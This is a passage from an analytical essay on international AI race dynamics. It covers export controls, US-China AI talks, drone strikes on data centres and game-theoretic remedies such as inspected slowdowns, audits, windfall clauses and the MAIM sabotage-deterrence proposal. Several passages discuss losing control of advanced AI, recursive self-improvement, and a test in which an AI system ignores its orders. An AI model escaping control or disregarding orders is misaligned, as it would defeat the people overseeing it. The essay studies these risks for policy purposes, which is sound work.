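Moderate controls let Ardia avoid a war, though it loses some sales. Under severe controls, the danger comes from Belmar instead, because it has a reason to act before the shortage weakens it. Controls that keep the balance of power steady are therefore safer than controls meant to give the leader an unbeatable advantage.

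American policy since 2022 has not followed either course for long. The 2022 export controls were a mild preventive measure, but the decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China looks more like trade policy, as does the treatment of the United Arab Emirates. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) describes how years of diplomacy won the Emirates the same access to top AI chips as European countries. The mild controls and later exceptions suggest that Washington expects an important shift in power but not a decisive one, though different officials may have wanted different things.

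Anthropic wants tighter controls. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee on the company's behalf that access to chips and chipmaking tools is the most important factor within American control that could let China close the gap. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* argues that democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid wasting it. The policy would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so the company's support for it can't show whether it fears Chinese power or competition from Chinese products.

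Amodei has also made an argument that fits the free-riding explanation. In a 2025 interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, he said that export controls could create a margin of safety. If America were two years ahead of China, it might spend six months of that lead on making its AI safe. The delay he announced in 2026 is between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China that he now estimates, so it at most matches the quarter in his example. But export controls don't slow Anthropic's American rivals, which are only a few months behind it, so the controls can give the United States time to be careful without giving any one company a reason to use it.

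### Talking to Beijing

The US and Chinese governments both rejected a slowdown in September. The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused and that China dismissed Amodei's essay as a "Cold War playbook". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the essay an attempt to hold back China's AI with technological barriers and keep American dominance. This criticism had some basis. According to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wanted a slowdown only if China couldn't use it to overtake the United States and its allies, and he combined it with tighter limits on chips and chipmaking equipment.

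A few days later the same two governments agreed to talk. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both official statements. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese State Council described the same arrangements but called the subject AI. Trump uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI, so the American wording is little evidence of what Washington expects from the technology.

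In November, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China were setting up a direct channel so that either could quickly warn the other of a serious AI incident, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He said they also expected to share their best methods of testing advanced models before release. UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* adds that he was about to travel to Shenzhen for another meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, and that the two countries were discussing tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction.

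The channel fits a shared hazard better than a shift in power. Shared testing methods could make accidents less likely, and a prompt warning could stop one side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. Neither government offered to limit what it builds or to reassure the other about how it would use a large lead. A government that expected its rival to dominate it within a few years would care most about both. But states often begin with what is easiest to agree on, so the modest agenda is only weak evidence that the two governments don't fear a shift in power.

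Free-riding between the two countries explains why the talks went no further. Each government gains from its own companies' speed and bears only part of the harm if an AI escapes control. Bessent spoke of combining competition with responsible leadership.

### Attacks on data centres

The clearest attacks on data centres so far came from Iran. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a war against Iran over its alleged nuclear weapons programme, and Iranian drones hit the Gulf soon afterwards. Newsmax's *Iran Hits Amazon's Gulf Data Centers, Targeting US Tech* (2026) reported that Amazon had confirmed drone strikes on two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. Banks, payment systems and phone services in the region failed.

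Iran gave military reasons for attacking Amazon data centres. TechRadar's *Iran state media says strikes on AWS data centers were deliberate* quotes the semi-official Fars News Agency as saying that the attack was meant to identify the centres' role in supporting the enemy's "military and intelligence activities". In July Iran said it had hit Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Sputnik's *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026) reports that the stated reason was retaliation for American strikes on the site of a nuclear power station.

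None of these statements mentions American progress in AI, and Iran is not a serious competitor in the race. Iran was already at war and attacked computers it thought were helping the other side, much as it might have bombed a railway. The power-shift explanation predicts that a country will attack before its rival becomes stronger, but these attacks came after the war had started.

The drone attacks do show how much damage this kind of strike can cause. In mid-September, more than six months after the first drones, one damaged site in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain were still mostly offline, according to the *Hindustan Times* article. OpenAI had agreed to be the first tenant of a huge new data-centre complex in the Emirates but still hadn't signed a lease. Iran may have slowed the building of AI in the Gulf without intending to. A government that wanted to slow a rival could learn from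 this, although losing one site hurts a company much less if it can move the work elsewhere, as Amazon told its customers to do.

Secret sabotage is harder to rule out, because it can pass for an accident and both the attacker and the victim may prefer to keep quiet about it. Theft may also be more attractive than sabotage, because it narrows the gap without open conflict. Anthropic delayed a model because of the danger of theft, though its prospectus doesn't identify the potential thieves.

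### Why years of peace prove little

Even if nobody attacked a rival's AI project to stop it between 2023 and 2026, that would not be strong evidence against the power-shift explanation, because it predicted peace for most of those years. Many leaders doubted that AI would soon decide wars, so they expected only a small shift in power. A war between the United States and China could also destroy far more than half of what they are disputing. In Powell's model, no shift in power makes such a war worthwhile unless a later war would be much less destructive.

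The four years without an attack are only weak evidence against the explanation. Suppose someone gives the explanation a 50% chance of being right, and thinks the chance of an attack in those years was 5% if it is right and 1% if it is wrong. Since no attack happened, they should lower the probability that it is right to 49%. If the explanation had implied a 60% chance of an attack, that probability would fall to 29%.

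The free-riding explanation is easier to check because researchers can test it against every release and policy document. The power-shift explanation applies mainly to rare moments when a government expects a large shift in power and can still prevent it without unacceptable losses. Counting how often each explanation's predictions have come true would therefore favour the free-riding explanation even if both were equally sound.

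American conduct in 2026 is better evidence than the mere absence of an attack. The United States feared both Iran's nuclear technology and China's AI, but it went to war with Iran and opened talks with China. The power-shift explanation predicts this difference because China has nuclear weapons and Iran did not, but so does any account in which governments avoid fighting countries that can destroy their cities. A stronger test would be a state without nuclear weapons that seemed close to building AGI first. No such case has arisen yet, because both countries leading the race have nuclear weapons.

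## Remedies for underprovided safety

In Abraham and colleagues' game, a country gains by rushing against a careful rival when (0.5 − x)(A − B) > c, where x is the careful country's chance of beating one that rushes, A and B are the winner's and loser's payoffs, and c is the shared harm. A remedy can raise x, bring A and B closer together, persuade governments that c is larger than they thought, or add a penalty for rushing. Some of these remedies would also change how much a rival fears a shift in power.

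### Slowing down together

An agreement with inspections reduces the expected gain from cheating. In the earlier example with A = 100, B = 20, x = 0.3 and c = 10, a country gets 66 by rushing alone, 60 if both test and 50 if both rush. Suppose inspectors have a chance v of catching a cheat early enough for the other country to rush too. The cheat then expects 66 − 16v, which is less than 60 if v is above 37.5%, so inspectors can deter cheating even if they miss more than half of it. A bigger prize requires much better inspections. If A were 500, inspectors would have to catch nearly 90% of cheats. Abraham and colleagues consider verification essential to any agreement but don't explain how it would work.

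Gan calculates how much the reduction in risk depends on every lab taking part. In his three-lab race, each lab uses half of its computing power for capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. The table shows how far that chance falls if one lab cuts that half, or if all three do.

| Share spent on capability research | Only one lab cuts | All three cut |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 68% | 52% |
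| **5%** | 65% | 40% |
| **0.06%** | 57% | 6% |

Even when one lab almost stops, the other two cut their share only from 50% to 35%. Even a moderate agreement would help. If the labs could accept a delay of at most 12 months, the best common rule would lower the chance of catastrophe to 47%.

These figures depend on Gan's assumptions about the danger, and nobody has yet tried a binding agreement of this kind. Players in the race experiment tended to copy their opponent's last choice, which gives some support to the idea that developers would be cautious if their rivals were.

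An agreement's effect on the balance of power depends on how it slows development. Suppose Ardia is nine months of full-speed work ahead of Belmar. If both countries add a 60-day wait, Ardia still finishes nine months before Belmar. If both work at half speed, Ardia finishes 18 months before Belmar, so Belmar spends twice as long facing a rival it can't match. Fudenberg and Koh's form of pacing avoids this because the laggard races until it catches up, but then Ardia has to give up its lead.

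### Agreeing about the danger

If both governments come to believe that c is larger than the gain from rushing alone, and each knows that the other believes it, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game. Abraham and colleagues cite nuclear arms control and the Biological Weapons Convention as cases in which rivals held back because they recognised a common danger.

The evidence that would convince a government of the danger could also make it more afraid of its rival. The attack on Hugging Face persuaded Amodei that developers should slow down. A general who read the same reports might conclude that swarms of AI agents would make a good weapon, and that his country must not be the last to have them. Evidence that AI systems are unreliable is less likely to have this effect than evidence that they are powerful. A test showing that a system ignores its orders gives a government a reason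 to be careful, but little reason to want one like it.

### Computing prices and safety subsidies

A government or a large supplier of computing power could also influence safety through prices. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race in which each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of all the developers' performance, and a disaster harms everyone. Safety is harder to achieve in a more capable system, and θ measures how much harder. If θ is 2, raising performance by 1% lowers the odds of avoiding disaster by about 2% unless the developer spends more on safety.

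Suppose computing power becomes cheaper and a developer doubles the amount it uses for both performance and safety. Each grows with the square root of the computing power spent on it, so both rise by 41%. If the odds of avoiding disaster were 4 to 1 before, they fall to about 2.8 to 1 when θ is 2 but rise to about 4.8 to 1 when θ is 0.5. Higher prices therefore make the race safer only if θ is above 1. In general, θ must be above α/β, where α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with computing power. Jensen and colleagues note that there is much less research on α than on β, so it is hard to know whether higher prices would help. Their results also come from solving the model for many sets of numbers, not from a general proof.

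If two developers differ only in how bad they think a disaster would be, it is in many cases safer to subsidize the less worried one. With an advantage, it feels less pressure to hurry, and its more worried rival won't cut safety much to catch up. If the more worried developer gets the subsidy instead, the less worried one may cut safety to keep up.

Labs in Gan's model also speed up when safety research improves. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs didn't change their pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs raise the share of computing power they use for capability from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%.

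A price rise that applies everywhere slows both countries, while one that applies only to Belmar works like an export control. Safety subsidies affect power less obviously, by making Ardia's AI more likely to work. As in an earlier example, this can lead Belmar to attack.

### Sharing the winner's gains

A transfer from winner to loser makes winning less important. In the example above, moving 20 points from the winner to the loser would leave them with 80 and 40. A country that rushed alone would then gain only 8 points, less than the shared harm of 10, so the prisoner's dilemma would become a coordination game.

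A windfall clause is a promise by AI companies to give a large part of any enormous profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds this promise to Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a company with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1 ran an 80% risk of disaster. If every company promises 83% of the prize to causes it values 80% as much as keeping the money, losing becomes much less bad, and enmity in effect falls to 0.2. That is no more than the lead, so the leader can choose complete safety. Its expected payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.83, even though it gives most of the prize away, because it no longer has an 80% chance of ending up with nothing.

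The more dangerous the race, the more a company has to gain from such a clause. With these numbers, the leader would accept one even if it valued the donations only about a sixth as much as keeping the money. A leader that could be completely safe without the clause would only lose by joining. The clause could be written to take effect only once every company has signed, so that none gives up its profits while a competitor keeps its own.

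However, the winner might become powerful enough to obstruct the courts and keep the money. A national government might still be able to force a company to pay, but nobody could force a state. Ardia's promise to share its gains would give Belmar less reason to attack only if Belmar believed it, and even then Belmar would still fear Ardia's army.

### Penalties and regulation

In the example with c = 10, a fine of more than 6 points would stop Ardia from rushing when Belmar is careful. If Belmar is rushing, the fine has to exceed 16, because Ardia suffers the shared harm either way. Regulators may therefore need much heavier penalties to end a race than to prevent one.

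*To regulate or not* examines when regulation helps. In its model, two developers race for a prize much larger than anything they earn on the way. A reckless developer works s times as fast as a careful one, but has a probability p of losing everything in a setback. If two careful developers each earn 1 a month on average, two reckless ones each earn s(1 − p), because they share the same prize sooner but may lose it. A reckless developer racing a careful one takes the whole prize and earns 2s(1 − p) on average, while its rival earns nothing.

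Two developers do better if both are careful than if both are reckless when s(1 − p) is less than 1. But developers in the model copy whatever earns most, and against an even mix of careful and reckless rivals, recklessness earns more when s(1 − p) is greater than 1/3. So when s(1 − p) is between 1/3 and 1, everyone is reckless but would be better off if everyone were careful.

| Chance of a setback | What developers do if left alone | Effect of requiring safety |
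|---|---|---|
| **Below 33%** | They are reckless | Leaves them worse off |
| **33% to 78%** | They are reckless | Leaves them better off |
| **Above 78%** | They are careful | None |

These figures are for reckless developers who work one and a half times as fast. If they work three times as fast, regulation helps when the risk is between 67% and 89%.

The first row is a poor guide to policy on advanced AI. According to the paper, the results don't change if a setback also hurts the other racers. But the model leaves out harm to anyone outside the race, and the most a developer can lose is its winnings. By this measure, a 30% chance of a disaster that killed millions would be acceptable. The result makes more sense for risks that fall mainly on the developers and their investors, such as a product that fails.

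The model also suggests that the usual kind of fine may not work. Regulators sometimes catch a reckless developer, which then earns nothing for that step of the race. When the prize is close, this penalty doesn't change the limits in the table, because a developer cares little about income from a single step. When the prize is a million steps away, frequent detection makes recklessness rare. To deter a company close to AGI, a regulator would have to threaten the prize itself, perhaps by blocking the release.

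Jensen and colleagues cite a later study by Han and others, which found that both taxes on unsafe development and subsidies for safe development can reduce risk, but that only taxes can go too far and suppress useful innovation. A government can tax or subsidize only the developers under its control. If Ardia's rules slow only Ardia, Belmar has less to fear from Ardia, but Ardia may start to worry that Belmar will overtake it.

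### Outside audits and the White House accord

An outside audit can help developers trust each other, but only if they can see the result. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia on 29 September 2026, provides for audits without requiring the companies to publish what the auditors find. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company agrees to four layers of oversight:

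- It will monitor its models during training and use, particularly for dangers involving cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons, and make sure they don't break into other systems.
- An internal team will check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator will check the same things.
- An independent committee of the company's board will oversee the whole arrangement.

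The accord isn't a law and carries no penalties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, although the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. A company would therefore find it hard to compare its own audit with a competitor's, even if it could read both.

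The audits could still prevent accidents. A company that discovers a fault in its monitoring will often want to fix it for its own sake, as OpenAI did in September. But the accord doesn't change the reward for speed. Even if it led every lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's model would still be 54%. Adding a common limit on speed would reduce it to 4%. The model doesn't account for the quality of the audits. Turning the four layers into law, which the accord mentions as a possibility, would make them compulsory, but each company would still choose its own pace.

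In Gan's model, the labs would also slow down if each one immediately published every discovery about capabilities. No lab could then get ahead, so hurrying wouldn't help it win the prize. All the labs would be using the same research, so each would also bear the full danger its own work added. Real companies publish late and keep some work private, which brings back the reason to hurry.

The discoveries would also reach foreign rivals, an effect Gan leaves out. If Ardia's companies published everything, Belmar could catch up and would have less reason to attack, but Ardia would lose the advantage its government may be counting on. The accord does not help rivals catch up or remove the leading country's advantage, and foreign governments learn nothing from it about how Washington would use a large lead.

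### A moratorium out of self-interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), argues that countries might stop racing towards superintelligence without the threat of a penalty, because each would be better off. This is a reply to critics such as the American Enterprise Institute, which warned that if America stopped alone it would give China an enormous advantage.

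In the model, two states each choose once between racing and pausing. The winner gets 1 if its AI is safe, and the loser then gets 1 − W, where W is the advantage of winning. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, in which case both states lose C, while a winner that paused has no such risk. If two evenly matched states make the same choice, each wins half the time. A state that races alone wins about 82% of the time if success is fairly predictable, and 68% if it is less predictable.

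The table gives the outcomes for different values of C, calculated from the paper's formulas. When C is 2, losing control would be twice as bad as winning safely would be good.

| | Both race | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Winner takes all, fairly predictable race** | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| **Winner takes all, less predictable race** | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |
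| **Loser keeps 30%, fairly predictable race** | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |

If governments think that losing control would mean human extinction, C might be far above 8.9, and a pause would need no trust. A state that is behind is harder to persuade. In the predictable, winner-takes-all race, if the leader would win 80% of the time when both moved at the same speed, the laggard will join a pause only when C is above about 3.1. For C just below that, the leader pauses even though the laggard races.

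The weakest step in the argument is the claim that governments may be closer to such beliefs than most people assume. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters from experts, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park, and the safety institutes that several governments set up. This evidence shows that people are worried, but not that any government thinks losing control would be worse than losing the race. The polls used different questions, so they can't show a trend. The government actions date from 2023 and 2024. Since then, President Trump has revoked Biden's order, and both Washington and Beijing have rejected a slowdown.

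The paper lists several simplifications in its model. Real states can change their minds during the race, may disagree about the danger and could do something between racing and pausing. Their leaders also face elections. The model also caps W at 1, so losing to a rival is never worse than getting nothing. A government that feared conquest might put W at 3. In the fairly predictable race, C would then have to exceed 6.8, rather than 1.6, before a pause was possible.

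If both states pause in the model, one of them still builds a safe superintelligence, and when W is 1 the other still loses everything. Belmar faces the same shift in power, without the risk of an accident. Unlike this pause, a moratorium that kept both countries from building superintelligence would postpone the shift, but only for as long as each trusted the other not to build it in secret.

### Giving one careful developer a large lead

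A developer with no close rivals can take its time. Jensen and colleagues find that a third party can reduce the risk of disaster as much as it wants by giving one developer cheap enough computing power. The other developers can no longer compete, so the favoured one can afford to spend heavily on both performance and safety. A small subsidy may make the race more dangerous, because the rivals are still close enough to worry about. The result assumes that the developer cares only about winning. One that wants advanced AI as soon as possible might hurry even without rivals.

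In this model, rivals can compete but not attack. Suppose instead that Belmar can attack, and that each 0.1 of Ardia's lead in Armstrong and colleagues' model will raise Ardia's chance of winning a war by five percentage points. The five-point figure is invented, but a larger lead in AI would probably bring a larger military advantage. If war destroys a fifth of what the countries are disputing and both are patient, they can't avoid war when Ardia's chance of winning is set to rise by more than 25 points.

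| Ardia's lead | Risk of accident if enmity is 1 | Risk of accident if enmity is 0.5 | Rise in Ardia's chance of winning a war |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.2** | 80% | 60% | 10 points |
| **0.4** | 60% | 20% | 20 points |
| **0.6** | 40% | 0% | 30 points |
| **0.8** | 20% | 0% | 40 points |
| **1.0** | 0% | 0% | 50 points |

When enmity is 1, Ardia can't get the risk of an accident below 50% without provoking an attack. If enmity falls to 0.5, a lead of 0.5 removes the risk of an accident and is just small enough for peace. A larger lead is also compatible with peace if war would be more destructive. If war would destroy a third of what the two countries are disputing, even a lead of 1.0 needn't cause one.

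A lead over domestic competitors is less provocative than a lead over another country. Most of the pressure on the leading American companies comes from each other, because Chinese developers are further behind. The American government could give one careful company more time by slowing the others down, without widening the gap with China. But if it backed a single company, the Chinese government might see that company as a military project, and the remedy would still depend on the company being careful.

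Jensen and colleagues describe another possibility, from a 2022 paper by Stafford and Trager. A leader that is far enough ahead can gain by sharing some of its technology with the laggard if the laggard agrees to leave the race. Ardia would then have time for its tests, and Belmar would get technology now instead of a promise about the future. But once Belmar had closed its laboratories, it would depend on Ardia to keep sharing.

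## Remedies for a shift in power

According to Powell's condition, two patient countries can't avoid war if Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the expected rise in one side's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the disputed income that war destroys. This suggests making the shift smaller or slower, or changing how much an attack destroys and what it achieves. The rising country can also try to make its promises believable, which the condition assumes it can't do. None of these remedies makes AI safe by itself, because a government that has calmed its rivals may still build a system it can't control.

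### Bargaining over power

Suppose again that war would destroy a tenth of the income, and that Ardia's AI would raise its chance of winning from 30% to 70%. Belmar would attack. Ardia could instead offer to limit its AI so that its chance rises only to 40%. That shift of 10 points is just under the 11 that lead to war. Once stronger, Ardia could insist on 0.36 a year, compared with the 0.27 it would expect if Belmar attacked. Belmar could keep up to 0.64, slightly more than the 0.63 it expects from attacking.

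Chadefaux relies on such deals when he argues that states which can bargain over their power need never fight. One of his examples is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Britain had the largest navy after the First World War, but the United States had the stronger economy and planned to build a fleet "second to none". In 1919, President Wilson's adviser Edward House warned that relations between the two countries were starting to resemble those between Britain and Germany before the war. Under the treaty, the United States scrapped 15 existing warships and 11 unfinished ones. The case shows that a rising state will sometimes give up power, but nobody can know whether Britain and the United States would have fought without the treaty.

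Slowing the shift can also prevent an attack, even if Ardia ends up just as strong. In the earlier example, Ardia's chance of winning rose by 40 points over eight years, and each country valued next year's income at 95% of this year's. Belmar attacked because Ardia could leave it at most 58% of the total. If the same rise takes 16 years, Ardia can secure only about 30% for itself by waiting and then fighting. It can therefore leave Belmar about 70%, more than the 63% Belmar expects from attacking at once. But if both countries valued next year's income at 99% of this year's, Belmar would attack even with the slower shift.

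AI is harder to bargain away than battleships because a government can scrap a ship but can't hand back knowledge. Chadefaux also points out that power sometimes increases in large steps, as when a state acquires its first nuclear weapon, and then small concessions aren't enough. If an AI system either can or can't disarm a rival, Ardia has no partial concession to offer.

The sources of power may also be sources of wealth. Chadefaux doubts that China would give up economic growth just to reassure its neighbours. The same AI can write software for a bank and design a missile, so limits on its military use often limit its commercial use too. If the limits cost Ardia more than 0.1 a year in lost growth, it would do better to build the system and let Belmar attack.

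Leaders who accept limits can suffer for it at home. In 1930 the Japanese prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, signed a follow-up to the Washington treaty. Many in the army and on the right considered this treason, and one of his opponents tried to assassinate him. Japan abandoned the naval treaties in the mid-1930s.

A deal to balance power makes AI safer only if it limits what the countries build. A common ceiling on capability reduces both the shift in power and the danger of an accident, but states can also keep a balance by compensating whoever falls behind. When Russia's victories over Turkey alarmed Austria after 1769, the partition of Poland compensated Austria with territory. If Ardia similarly compensated Belmar by sharing its technology, power would stay balanced, but two countries would have the dangerous system. The race between them would also be closer, which usually reduces safety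 in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

### When progress is hard to see

Chadefaux's proof assumes that each state knows how strong the other is. He made this assumption to keep the theory simple and says it isn't realistic. Navies came fairly close to meeting it, since a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide.

Suppose a treaty lets Ardia's chance of winning rise by a fixed amount, but Ardia might be building the full system in secret. If it is, its chance will reach 70% and Belmar will get at most 0.37 a year. If it isn't, assume it gives Belmar as much as it can. Belmar gets 0.63 by attacking now. The table shows how little suspicion it takes to make attacking better for Belmar.

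| Rise the treaty allows | Most Ardia can leave Belmar if it complies | Chance of cheating that makes Belmar attack |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.73 | 28% |
| **5 points** | 0.685 | 17% |
| **10 points** | 0.64 | 4% |

A treaty that allows a rise of 10 points would keep the peace between two countries that knew everything about each other. Real countries don't, so a single rumour of cheating would be enough to break it. If inspectors can't be sure of detecting cheating, the limits have to be much stricter than Powell's condition requires.

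Computing power is the easiest part of AI to count. Hendrycks and colleagues compare advanced chips to enriched uranium, and they cite analyses that found a correlation of over 95% between the computing power behind an AI model and its score on standard tests. They think satellites could easily find undeclared data centres. But inspectors who count chips won't detect better ways of using them. Delaney thinks a large algorithmic breakthrough could catch China unawares, though progress has been steady enough that such a breakthrough would be surprising.

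The European Coal and Steel Community of 1951 suggests what a treaty on computing power might look like. France and Germany put two industries they needed for war under a common authority, which monitored production and could fine members that broke its rules. Chadefaux notes that the authority had no physical means of enforcing its decisions. It could still give early warning, and a member that kept breaking its precise rules would have revealed its intentions. But the Community's members also wanted to trade with each other, while American and Chinese AI companies have less to gain from sharing an industry.

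### Threatening the project

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would prevent a dangerous shift by threatening the project that causes it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that one state's superintelligence would threaten its rivals whether or not the state kept control of it. An uncontrolled AI could harm everyone, while a controlled one might give the state a "strategic monopoly", power great enough to overturn nuclear deterrence and leave its rivals at its mercy. They conclude that a great power wouldn't wait to find out which would happen.

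They also think AI projects are easy to disrupt. Leading developers train their models in a few enormous data centres, and burying one would take three to five times as long as building it above ground and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars. A rival could begin with spying, move on to covert sabotage and open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only if those failed. A state that expects rivals to stop its project has little reason to start it.

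Deterrence usually protects something by making it hard or risky to attack. MAIM instead requires attacks to stay easy, low-risk and effective, because the threat of sabotage prevents the shift in power. Debs and Monteiro similarly argue that the threat of attack can stop a state from arming, and their argument depends just as much on detecting the programme in time.

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM already describes the AI superpowers' position. They think it needs no treaty, only a shared recognition that each side can sabotage the other. Data centres are certainly vulnerable, but there is little sign that the two sides share this recognition. Michael Mazarr of RAND writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither government seems to be thinking this way, and that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual. When American companies slowed down in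 2026, they cited accidents, theft and safety research, not fear of Chinese sabotage.

Delaney separates this forecast from the recommendation that goes with it. Someone could expect states to sabotage each other's projects and still think it a bad idea to encourage the sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend strengthening the arrangement. They want governments to make clear how they would respond to particular actions, and to build data centres far from cities. They also want inspections that can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. Governments would agree not to protect their data centres against attack, much as the superpowers limited missile defences in 1972.

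### Objections to MAIM

The first difficulty is knowing when a rival has become dangerous. Mazarr finds it hard to imagine intelligence on AI progress reliable enough to justify starting a war. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that any race to superintelligence has this problem. They argue that governments would be just as ignorant and frightened without MAIM, and that inspections would make them less so.

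They are right that ignorance would be dangerous anyway. But a policy that makes attacks easy also makes it easier to act on a mistake, as in the earlier example of a secret weapons programme. The number of frightened rivals matters too, since Hendrycks and colleagues expect a project to fail if any one rival finds it unacceptable. If three rivals each have an independent 5% chance a year of mistaking a harmless project for a dangerous one, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 14%.

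It is also unclear what a rival would have to do to provoke an attack. Mazarr expects superintelligence to come from a thousand small steps, none of which will look worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design the next generation of AI with no human involved. They add that deterrence can work without a precise line. For example, American generals have said that a destructive enough cyberattack on essential infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be.

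That example involves an attack, which a government can recognise even if it hasn't decided how much damage it will tolerate. Automating research is more gradual. If a rival watched the speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic grow from nearly double to three or five times, it would have no obvious moment to act. Another critic of MAIM, David Abecassis, objects that a recursion might finish within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most forecasts it takes months or years, and that inspections could support drawing the line earlier if it turns out to be faster.

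Mazarr's objection that an attacker would have to hit hundreds of sites is weaker if the aim is only delay. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the most advanced work depends on a few huge data centres and on chip supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years. They also consider security at most laboratories very lax. But a developer can spread its training over more places and improve its security, so this reply to Mazarr gets weaker the longer the threat of attack lasts.

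Sabotage could also lead to war. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a response by RAND analysts to the original proposal, warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", and Mazarr repeats the warning. He argues that MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War. The superpowers stayed at peace because each could still retaliate after a first strike, so striking first achieved nothing, whereas MAIM depends on striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference, saying that MAIM was never a theory of retaliation, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They also think a known sequence of escalating steps is safer than the unplanned attacks that would otherwise happen.

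Later events have weakened the comparison with Iran. Israel and the United States were at war with Iran within nine months of bombing its nuclear sites, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Escalating in steps makes it easier to stop early, but it doesn't determine which side backs down if they reach the last step.

### Whether the threat would stop a race

Another objection is that the threat may not deter a state even if rivals would carry it out. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Rehman and colleagues as arguing that a state that stops its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys, so it may as well continue.

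Suppose a finished system is worth 100 points to Ardia, the project costs 10, and Belmar's sabotage would succeed 80% of the time. Ardia expects to gain 20 − 10 = 10 points from trying, so it tries. To deter Ardia, Belmar has to succeed more than 90% of the time or do further damage. If each successful attack did 20 points of further damage, Ardia's expected result would fall to −6. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could threaten targets unrelated to AI, but the more harm Belmar adds, the more likely Ardia is to hit back.

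Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat can help without stopping the race, by pushing developers towards safer methods. Suppose Ardia could also build its system more slowly, with people directing the research. That system would be worth only 60, but Belmar would fear it less and stop it only 10% of the time. The table shows Ardia's expected value after subtracting 10 points for the project.

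| | No threat of sabotage | Belmar threatens sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| **Fully automated research** | 90 | 10 |
| **Research directed by people** | 50 | 44 |

The threat changes how Ardia builds, though it doesn't stop Ardia from building. This is the most persuasive case for MAIM. But Belmar must be able to tell the two methods apart and must leave the slower one alone. If Belmar attacked both equally often, Ardia would choose the faster one.

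MAIM gives more weight to the shared danger of an accident than most remedies for a power shift do. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a state that fully automated its AI research at top speed would probably lose control, so a threat aimed at that step could prevent an accident as well as a shift in power. They recall that the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, and they want governments to be about as strict. A cautious rival with a credible threat could hold a reckless one closer to that standard. But if both are willing to take large risks, neither will threaten the other over safety. The threat also wouldn't prevent harm from an unreliable system that a company had already sold to millions of customers.

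There is a further conflict over security. MAIM works better if rivals can see into each other's laboratories, and Delaney notes that a supporter might therefore want laboratories to stop short of the highest level of protection. But Anthropic delayed a model in 2026 partly because it feared theft, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want strong protection for model weights against terrorists. A laboratory can't easily keep out criminals while leaving itself open to Chinese intelligence.

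Delaney compares three broad outcomes: a nuclear war that starts with sabotage, a joint slowdown that sabotage brings about, and an unopposed American race. Suppose, for illustration, that a race has a 50% chance of ending in a loss of control and a slowdown reduces this to 20%. If nuclear war is just as bad as losing control, sabotage is worthwhile as long as the chance of nuclear war is below 37.5%. If the extra time reduces the chance of losing control only to 45%, the limit falls to about 9%. Someone who thinks safety research needs years more might therefore accept a risk of nuclear war that an optimist would find far too high.

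### Restraint and resilience

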